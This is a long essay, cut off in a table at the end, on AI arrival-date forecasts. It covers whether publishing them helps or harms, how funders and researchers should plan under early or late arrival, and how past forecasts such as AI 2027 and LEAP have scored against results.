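This harm would be worst if transformative AI arrives late. Ord imagines it coming in 2035. By then, people may have dismissed the idea of catastrophic AI risk because so many years had passed without a transformation. Those who had spent years preparing would have little influence just when governments needed their advice. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks quite likely, *AI 2027* will gain credibility instead.

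One reader of Ord's essay thought forecasters should therefore name a cautious year, so that their warnings stay relevant for longer. Another answered that warning about an early date can be more prudent, even if that date is less than 50% likely, because people need to prepare for it. Leaving the year out of the title would partly satisfy both.

Brundage worried that people concerned about AI could look unserious if they spent too much effort speculating about something so uncertain and too little on making existing systems safer, even if none of their predicted dates had been missed. He thought the risk was greatest for people with no special skill in forecasting. He still thought the community should be willing to say strange things for a good reason, and he offered the argument only as a possible tie-breaker.

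Forecasting a late date can also do harm. If officials read that AGI is expected in 2050, they may put off training people to test AI systems and then find that they need those testers in 2030. The forecaster would also lose credibility, but that would matter less than the lack of preparation.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A warning that works may later look wrong. Suppose forecasters say that dangerous AI will probably arrive in 2028, governments agree to slow down in response, and the AI arrives in 2035 instead. The forecast had the effect the forecasters wanted, but many people will remember only that 2028 was uneventful. The millennium bug, a fault that threatened to make computers misread the year 2000, had a similar result. Programmers spent years fixing it, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the danger was real.

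*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, describes two ways in which a successful forecasting system could undermine itself. In one, people act on its predictions, the predictions fail, and the public stops trusting it. In the other, a gloomy forecast comes true because people believe it. They may panic, grab resources for themselves, or decide that effort is pointless if failure is certain. Elmore similarly says that timelines can frighten newcomers who want to help, without showing them what to do.

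The proposal is to publish several scenarios together and state what will happen "if no action is taken". The AI Futures Project's conditional forecasts come close to this. Such forecasts would be hard to check after a slowdown, because nobody could observe what would have happened without it. Forecasters could also use the condition to excuse a bad prediction.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by also predicting the steps along the way. In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo projected a path on which AI would make software engineers five times as fast by June 2027. If governments imposed a slowdown that month, outsiders with access to the companies' figures could check whether the forecast had been on track until then.

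### How much difference public forecasts make

Defenders of publication reply that AI companies and their investors don't need outsiders to tell them that AI is improving. Companies see their own unreleased models and have to plan years of spending on chips. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was already predicting that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A published forecast that agrees with him can't add much to his urgency.

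A little evidence supports this reply. Responding to Elmore's post, the corresponding author on an influential timelines paper said they had worried before publication that it would encourage investment, but didn't feel that it had. They said the venture capitalists who took an interest mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build products on top of existing models, since few could afford to invest in the biggest AI companies. They hadn't noticed any jump in the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. They had also met very few people who sincerely believed in short timelines and weren't scared by them.

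This is the experience of one person, who mostly heard from people who chose to get in touch. Aschenbrenner's fund is a clear counterexample on investment. The reply is still convincing for the leading AI companies, which have better information than almost any forecaster, but less so for governments, whose officials often know little about unreleased models. Public forecasts could therefore have the most influence on governments, both in persuading them to regulate AI and in persuading them to race.

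Secrecy also has risks. If independent forecasters kept their work private, AI companies would still have their own forecasts, but voters and most legislators would have to rely on whatever those companies chose to announce, and the companies have a financial interest in what people believe. Governments would have less warning and be more likely to act in a panic when AI surprised them. Confidential briefings could inform a few officials, but other people couldn't check the reasoning, and a leak might suggest that somebody had been hiding the danger.

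Forecasters can also limit the loss of credibility by publishing ranges. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. An uneventful 2027 would not contradict that statement. Regular updates also help, because readers come to expect forecasts to change with the evidence. But ranges are less memorable. The reader who prompted Ord's suggestion had tried saying "between 2030 and 2040" to friends, who seemed to find it vague and unhelpful. A forecaster who avoids naming a single year may lose some of the attention that makes publication valuable.

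### What would show which effect is larger

Nobody has measured whether published forecasts do more to reduce or increase risk. Counting the people and money they attract to each field would help, but the raw totals could mislead. Suppose a forecast brings 100 people into AI safety and 1,000 into building more capable AI. If 1,000 people already work on safety and 100,000 on capabilities, safety grows by 10% and capabilities by only 1%. Publication could then be worthwhile even though it drew ten times as many people into capabilities. It could still be harmful if those 1,000 included a few founders of important companies, or if the safety recruits did little useful work.

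AI companies and safety organisations could ask new employees what made them apply and what they would otherwise be doing. Researchers could look at share prices and private funding just before and after several forecasts came out, and compare them with similar periods without a forecast. Investors' internal memos would be better evidence, because they might show whether a forecast changed a decision or was only cited in support of one already made.

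Researchers could study rivalry by giving officials the same early date for transformative AI with different explanations, one stressing the danger to everyone and the other the advantage of building it first. They could then ask whether the officials would rather negotiate a pause or spend more on beating China. If the early date increased support for racing even when the explanation stressed danger, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

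If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, researchers could test the credibility argument. They would survey people now about whether they have heard of *AI 2027*, what they think it predicted and how much they trust people who warn about AI, then ask the same people again in early 2028. If trust fell much further among those who had heard of the scenario than among otherwise similar people who hadn't, that would support Ord's argument. The first survey has to happen before 2027 ends, because afterwards people may misremember what they believed before.

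## Do early and late arrival call for different plans?

A forecast of the date can improve a plan only if different dates call for different plans. Brundage and Elmore think they rarely do, while tlevin and Shulman name decisions where they do. Several people have estimated how much good the same effort would do if AI arrived in one year or another, how much value a slow project loses because it might finish too late, and how fast a funder should spend.

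### The same effort in 2027, 2035 and 2045

In January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor published a research note for Forethought comparing three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They compared only the leverage in each scenario, not how likely each date is.

They distinguish two ways of doing good. Takeover impact is the reduction in the probability of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Trajectory impact comes from improving the futures in which AI doesn't take over, for example by stopping someone from using AI to stage a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. People who argue about which dates matter most usually compare only how much risk they could remove, and overlook how good the future would be if takeover were avoided.

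Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum version of the note, explains that the scale for the value of the future runs from 0, if AI takes over, to 1, for the best achievable future. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together. They estimated each probability assuming that AI has not taken over and that the problems in the rows above have not happened.

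| Probability | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains with each other | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
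| Value of the future (product) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

MacAskill is about four times as pessimistic as Taylor, but they agree that the future is worth most if AI research is automated around 2035. By their rounded totals, it is worth 29% and 54% more than in the 2027 scenario. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

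The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.157. Correcting this error reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 in her figures from 93% to 75% but doesn't change the order of the dates.

### What drives the estimate

MacAskill and Taylor write that the future is worth less in the 2027 scenario mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely. In their table, the row for concentration of power makes 2035 better than 2027 by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill, and the row for other catastrophes reduces that advantage by 1 or 2 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from the table's last two rows. Without them, 2035 would be only 4% better on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's.

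Those two rows are also the least reliable. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about the last. However, the row about values also partly reflects concentration of power. If 100 people controlled everything, the first row would not count that case, but there would still be less chance that some of them had good values.

The low value of the 2045 scenario depends heavily on China. Taylor puts the probability that China gains a decisive lead over every other country at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. She and MacAskill both think such a lead would have a roughly 50% chance of leading to extreme concentration of power, much higher than they estimate for the United States. The note's main reasons for thinking the United States could lose its lead are that China may learn to make advanced chips and could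 expand its industry faster. One reader on LessWrong complained that the note hardly explains why the United States would fall behind. Someone who rejects the reasons it gives should rate a late arrival more highly.

MacAskill and Taylor admit that 2027 might easily have ranked first if they had made the estimates on a different day or with a slightly different model. They initially expected the future to be most valuable in the scenarios with the latest arrival. Their ranking of the dates therefore deserves little weight in planning. Their more useful point is that preventing a takeover is worth more when the rest of the future is likely to go well.

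### Researchers and funders may need different dates

The note's practical advice depends more on what people can do in the time available than on that table. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, experienced researchers can start helping immediately, but nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars, because the projects to spend it on don't yet exist. By 2035 a funder could have built up new organisations, and might be able to pay for research by thousands of AI systems that people know how to control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that people who can already work directly on preventing takeover should focus on early arrival, and that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035.

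Resources also compound. MacAskill and Taylor say that effective altruism has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035, and 6- to 55-fold by 2045. The upper rate is doubtful because it relies on growth in pledged money. Forethought explains in a footnote that pledges grew by 37% a year between 2015 and 2021 including $16.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by 24% without it. FTX's collapse in 2022 makes the larger figure a poor guide to growth and shows how quickly a movement can lose resources.

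For people trying to improve futures without a takeover, the note tentatively recommends planning for 2045. MacAskill and Taylor think society is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare and if AI then improves more slowly. If the probability of avoiding takeover were 60% with an early arrival and 84% with a late one, the same improvement to the future would be worth 1.4 times as much with a late arrival. But people who worry about AI currently have friends and colleagues inside the leading companies, and may have much less influence if a government or a Chinese company is in the lead by 2045. If that influence makes them 1.4 times as effective now as they would be in 2045, the advantage of planning for 2045 disappears.

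Which scenario to plan for also depends on how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and one in the 2035 scenario, while a funder could cut it by one point in 2027 and two in 2035. Using MacAskill and Taylor's values for the future, the researcher should plan for 2027 unless 2035 is at least 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely. The funder should plan for 2035 unless 2027 is at least 2.6 to 3.1 times as likely.

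Both should plan for 2035 if they think it is three times as likely as 2027, and for 2027 if they come to think it is four times as likely as 2035. They should plan for different dates only when the two scenarios are roughly equally likely. A big enough change in the forecast can therefore outweigh the differences in leverage that MacAskill and Taylor estimated, which is a point in favour of forecasting.

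### Slow projects under a wide forecast

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that planners should take a wide range of dates seriously rather than choose one scenario, because informed people disagree so much about the date and are individually so uncertain. His example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Under this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

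Ord concludes that governments should hedge against an early arrival, because the world would be least prepared then. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have hedged so much that they are neglecting projects that take five or ten years. He gives two examples of slow projects that succeeded, both from his own circle. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but we can't use them to estimate how often slow projects succeed, because they are only successes that Ord remembers.

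Ord's five-year book project kept 80% of its value on his own forecast, but it would keep much less on the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that AI better than top experts counts as transformative, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 (the middle of their range) and a 25% chance of arriving between 2028 and the end of 2031. A book begun now would then have a 75% chance of coming too late.

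| Project started in December 2026 | Value kept on Ord's forecast | Value kept on the shorter forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one year | Over 90% | 50% |
| Takes five years | 80% | 25% |

On Ord's forecast, the book is worth writing if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as work that pays off immediately. On the shorter forecast, it would have to do four times as much. The multiple would be about three at the 35% end of the range and nearly six at the 65% end. Some books would do that much more good than the alternative, but many wouldn't.

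The book compares better with an alternative that takes a year, because that alternative might also come too late. The book would then need to do only twice as much good. This is often the fairer comparison, since almost nobody can offer help that works the same day. People who reject a slow project because AI will probably arrive first should also discount whatever they would do instead for the chance that it comes too late.

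Ord's own argument also limits how much a planner should update on one new forecast. Someone who gave equal weight to his forecast and the shorter one would expect the book to keep about 53% of its value, so it would have to be 1.9 times as good as immediate work. But the experts he relied on have also changed their forecasts. In *Broad Timelines* he quoted Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person in any office work. Patel has since shortened his timeline, although Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

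When the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed Ord in July 2026, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was still 2038, though he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He gave the example of trying to build a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

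He also pointed out that leaders may change during a longer wait. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, and different companies may lead the industry. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on current leaders, and he worries about people giving up their principles to please them. A forecast of early arrival makes such compromises look more worthwhile than they would be if AI came late.

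### The case for working mostly on early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of *Broad Timelines* but thought most people should focus on an early arrival. He estimated about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought effort does more good if AI arrives early, because fewer people are working on that case, the risk is higher, and it is easier to design a solution for a world that resembles today's. He expected work aimed at an early arrival to remain more useful if AI came late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI came early.

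That last claim makes a large difference. Suppose an early-focused project does 3 units of good if AI arrives early, and a late-focused project does 4 units if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. If the early-focused project were worthless after a late arrival, a planner should choose it only when the probability of early arrival is above 57%. If it kept half its value, the threshold would be 45%, and if it kept all of it, 25%. Two people with the same forecast could easily choose different projects because one expects today's safety techniques to carry over to future AI and the other doesn't.

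A reader who replied to Delaney argued more simply that work for an early arrival has to happen now, while work for a late arrival can wait. This is right for projects that can be started just as well later. But founding a research field or training a generation of officials takes years however much money is available, so that work has to start long before the results are needed.

Another of Greenblatt's readers doubted that acting on short timelines does so little harm if AI comes late. In this reader's view, Anthropic and other companies have pushed the technology forward because they reasoned that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, so they should be at the forefront and make it safe. This objection applies much more strongly to building advanced AI than to most safety research. Still, it shows that "work on early arrival" includes some actions that would do far more harm than others if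 the forecast is wrong.

Arrival dates also matter to people who study problems other than alignment, such as how to share power fairly after AGI. One of Ord's readers complained that many of these researchers implicitly assume they have plenty of time, and that almost no research reports explain how anyone would solve these problems if AI arrived soon. The reader's best answer was to pause AI development. If that is right, a shorter forecast should move some people from research to campaigning for more time.

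### Which kind of work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered the similar question of whether an hour of work on a distant danger is worth more now or closer to the time. Work on a specific problem usually gains from waiting, because people will understand the danger better and have better tools. Work that changes a movement's direction, improves people's skills or recruits others is usually better done early, because the benefits last longer or grow.

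He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early recruitment or better direction could be worth ten times as much. He assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on median estimates of 2040 and 2050 in a recent survey of experts.

With less time, these effects shrink. A movement that grows by 20% a year takes between 12 and 13 years to become ten times as large, but in five years it reaches only about two and a half times its original size. The penalty for early research also disappears, because researchers can already see the systems they are worried about. Under Ord's framework, the priorities for arrival in 2028 are therefore nearly the opposite of those for arrival in 2050.

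His advice has held up fairly well even though forecasts have changed a lot. He recommended building the movement for a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. Anyone who followed that schedule would have turned to research in about 2024. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, they would have had about three years for it, which is uncomfortably short but much better than waiting until the 2030s. He also allowed for some early research, partly because a movement that never does any would struggle to attract people.

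### How fast to spend

In a 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled how a funder's spending should depend on when AGI arrives. The funder can spend on safety research or on influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. Each extra dollar spent in a year buys less than the one before. Research slowly becomes outdated, while influence fades faster, losing half its strength in under three years. The probability that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so additional preparation has little effect at first, then a large effect, then little again.

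The table shows how much of its money the funder should spend each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030. "Difficulty" means how much preparation it takes to make AGI go well.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

At medium difficulty, moving the median arrival date from 2040 to 2030 raises the spending rate from 12% to 30% a year, while moving it from 2050 to 2040 hardly changes the rate. If the funder's investments earned nothing, it would spend half its money in two years at 30%, and in between five and six years at 12%.

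A hard problem is a reason for the funder to spend quickly if AGI is close, so that it reaches the steep part of the curve in time, but to save if AGI is far away, until it can afford enough preparation to make a difference. A forecast of the date is therefore most valuable to a funder who thinks the problem is hard.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway, which the modellers consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Much of the wealth behind the starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and vanished within weeks. In the model, halving the budget lowers the probability of success by about 31%, and a funder with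 less money should save more at first.

The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower optimal spending rates, never above 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline. One likely reason is that its philanthropist values money left over after AGI arrives safely, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well. Both models favour faster spending if AGI is closer, but switching models could change a funder's spending more than moving its median forecast for AGI from 2050 to 2040.

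*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. It compares a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder that went from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and changed its spending accordingly, would raise its probability of success by 40%, for example from 20% to 28%. Correcting the opposite mistake would raise it by 20%.

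Smaller corrections were worth very little. Raising a funder's weight on the short timeline from 40% to 60% moves the median from about 2031 to 2029 but hardly affects the best schedule. This strongly supports Elmore's view that people shouldn't change their plans with every new forecast, though the result comes from the same uncertain model. It also means that a forecaster can help a funder far more by correcting a confident mistake than by refining a reasonable estimate.

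### Choosing a date to act on

In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney suggests a much simpler rule, which is to focus on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. He lists reasons to favour early or late dates and judges that the reasons for early dates are slightly stronger.

The target date varies widely between forecasters. It was early 2029 under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quoted, and would be about 2033 under Ord's own. Lifland and colleagues all give at least a 35% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, so their 30th percentile is no later than 2027. Someone who switched from Ord's forecast to theirs would bring their plans forward by about six years. If they followed the rule literally, they would then ignore everything that takes more than a year, even if they still thought there was a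 good chance of a much later arrival. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact at every date.

Some of his reasons depend on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then accounts for two-thirds of the total risk, so most of the effort should go there. But someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly be fatal whatever anyone did should concentrate on the late dates, where they have a better chance of changing the outcome. Two people can therefore agree about when AI will arrive and still choose different dates to work on.

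Delaney also thinks people should specialise, with those already working at leading AI developers or in key government roles focusing on very short timelines and secondary-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. Ord likewise told Wiblin that he wants people to cover different dates between them. If everyone planned for 2027, nothing would be ready for 2035. But specialising works only if somebody checks which dates nobody is planning for, and Delaney suggests measuring how much effort currently goes towards each date.

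### Governance before and after 2030

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Simeon Campos compared how promising different AI governance strategies would be if transformative AI arrived before 2030 or after it. The table shows which case he thought favored each strategy and how confident he was.

| Strategy | More promising if AGI arrives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading AI developers to take security seriously | Before 2030 | 85% |
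| Reaching senior researchers and highly motivated young people | Before 2030 | 80% |
| Improving governance inside companies | Before 2030 | 75% |
| Not publicising the risks of AGI to the general public | Before 2030 | 60% |
| Building the AI safety community in general | After 2030 | 90% |
| Building an AI safety community in China | After 2030 | 80% |
| Working with national governments | After 2030 | 65% |

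Campos reasoned that if AGI arrived before 2030, one of fewer than 15 existing companies would probably build it, so persuading even one researcher at such a company could help. Governments, by contrast, act only when voters care, and he thought changing enough voters' minds would probably take more than seven years.

As one reader complained, his percentages show how sure he was that a strategy would be better in one period, but not how much better. Being 90% sure that community building is slightly more useful after 2030 would hardly be a reason to change plans.

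Another reader thought Campos underestimated governments, because they would want a say in any technology that powerful. Governments did get involved, and by October 2026 the White House had a Super Intelligence Force. Campos had predicted only that national policy before 2030 wouldn't do much good, and it is too early to judge that. But an adviser who followed his table would have put less effort into national governments just before they became interested. Delaney, writing later, considers US government policy useful on almost any timeline, but agrees with Campos that work inside companies suits early dates and work in China suits later ones.

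Some of the advice also stops applying for reasons that have little to do with when AGI arrives. Campos wanted to avoid publicity because it might draw governments into the race, but he said this applied only while governments knew little about AGI. They now know a good deal about it, so his reason no longer holds.

The 2030 dividing line is also dated. In 2022 it was more than seven years away, about as long as Campos thought a major change in public opinion would take. Seven years from now is the end of 2033, so someone applying his reasoning today should compare the forecast with the time the strategy needs rather than with a fixed year.

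### Who needs to know the date

The same comparison works for most of these decisions. A forecast matters if it changes how likely transformative AI is to arrive before a project produces results, so which dates a planner needs to tell apart depends on how long the project takes.

| Decision | Who makes it | Where the date matters | Where it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to start a book, a doctorate or a new organisation | People without an urgent role already | Arrival within about five years or later | 2040 or 2050 |
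| How fast to spend | Large funders | A median near 2030 or near 2040 | One or two years either side of 2030; 2040 or 2050 |
| Whether to build AI or safety institutions in another region | Governments and large funders | Two years away or ten | 2040 or 2050 |
| Whether to work on preventing takeover now | Experienced researchers and company staff | Only if an early arrival is very unlikely | Most current forecasts |

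Funders and people who haven't yet committed to a career or a large project therefore have the most to gain from a forecast. An experienced safety researcher at an AI company can do useful work immediately and would have good reason to continue under either Ord's forecast or the AI Futures Project's. For nearly everyone, the important uncertainty is about roughly the next ten years. The main exception is projects that take decades, such as the reprogenetics research that funders have turned down.

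Within those ten years, the effect of a disagreement on plans also depends on its size. Ord's forecast and the AI Futures Project's differ enough to change whether a student should begin a doctorate or how quickly a foundation should spend its money. A disagreement between medians of 2029 and 2031 would usually change neither, unless a fixed date such as an election falls in between.

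## Are the forecasts accurate enough to act on?

A student or a foundation would make different choices under Ord's forecast than under the AI Futures Project's, so planners need to know how far to trust each one. In the earlier example with two programmes, the forecast was useful only if the forecaster was right more than 53% of the time.

Nobody can calculate that figure for AGI forecasts, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Three kinds of indirect evidence remain: old predictions whose dates have passed, forecasts of AI progress over a year or two, and how forecasters change their minds.

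### Old predictions and expert surveys

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it.

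If people in every decade say "about twenty years", their answer contains almost no information about the date. Recent forecasts don't follow that pattern, because the time remaining has shrunk. In Katja Grace's 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060, 38 years away. In her 2023 survey, it was 2047, 24 years away. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

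A median that moves 13 years in one year can't have been very reliable before the move, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and gave researchers a good reason to change their minds. Question wording makes about as large a difference. Researchers who are asked for the chance that AI will arrive by a set year give answers that imply later dates than those who are asked for the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. This wording effect doesn't explain the shift, because the questions were the same in both years, but it does suggest that many respondents have no settled view. Such a survey can't help a planner choose between 2035 and 2045, though it could correct someone who is sure AGI is centuries away.

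### Forecasts that people have scored

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, over the following years. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. On MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

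Eli Lifland says in the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts that he was among those who "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. Between 2021 and July 2022, his median year for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050.

A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and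 AI experts had given it 8.6%.

Forecasters did better in a survey about AI in 2025, taken around the end of 2024. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* with one from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
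| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 81% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than the starting best score of 2% suggests, because OpenAI announced partway through the survey that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. Forecasters underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Their errors went in both directions, and all were much smaller than the error on MATH.

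### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel so far

LEAP, the panel whose median forecast for AGI is 2050, should eventually provide the best evidence on experts' accuracy, because it surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first results, from 339 experts, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Two experts could therefore easily give a planner very different answers.

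So far, AI has tended to progress faster than the panel predicted. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI did so in November 2026, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the experts thought a solution equally likely in every year, their forecast implies only about an 8% chance of one by November 2026. They probably expected AI to improve, which would make the implied chance even lower.

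The panel similarly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about four years earlier than the experts had expected.

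These two misses are a good reason to think the panel's dates are more likely to be too late than too early. But they come from only two questions out of many, and people are more likely to notice large misses. They also don't show that 2050 is wrong for AGI, because someone can underestimate AI at mathematics and programming and still be right that it will take decades to master the rest of non-physical work.

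Readers also have to check what a panel was asked. One LEAP question had people predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probability of each outcome. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and the institute's presentation would make that person seem to give rapid progress a 25% chance. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the error and the institute corrected it, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

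### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it made many specific predictions. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out detailed hypotheses is valuable even if each one is unlikely.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people but be unreliable. The table gives some of the quantitative results and one result on the race between companies.

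| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging the individual predictions gave 0.75, with a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and, to their credit, preferred the lower range. With more data they raised the estimate to about 0.75 in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 0.7 to 0.9. They also recorded some clear misses for 2026. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story, and a survey meant to track public interest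 in AI showed no increase.

The authors had expected events to take longer than in the scenario, so a pace of 0.65 does not by itself mean their forecast failed. At that pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Those dates fit their original medians for AGI, 2028 and 2031, fairly well.

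The weakest result was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research at the leading companies, mainly because the AI Futures Project had started from too high an estimate. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The project told a reader that uplift had clearly grown during 2025, and that the grade was arguably too harsh because it also reflected the error in the starting estimate.

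In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Within nine months, estimates of progress had gone from well behind the field's best-known forecast to ahead of it on the measure that matters most to its story. Either one of those estimates is badly off or progress accelerated very sharply in 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they can't measure this speedup directly and have to rely on staff surveys and data that the companies choose to share.

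The grading also can't test the most important part of *AI 2027*, the dramatic events it predicts for 2027, when AI starts to improve itself. The predictions for 2025 concern ordinary progress in AI. A forecaster could get every 2025 benchmark right and still be wrong about self-improvement.

### The time-horizon trend

When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. METR found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though progress since 2024 looked faster. It calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do month-long software tasks within about five years.

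People who used the recent trend forecast more accurately than those who used the long one. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. The table shows what different doubling times would have predicted, starting 20 months earlier at one hour.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Predicted for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
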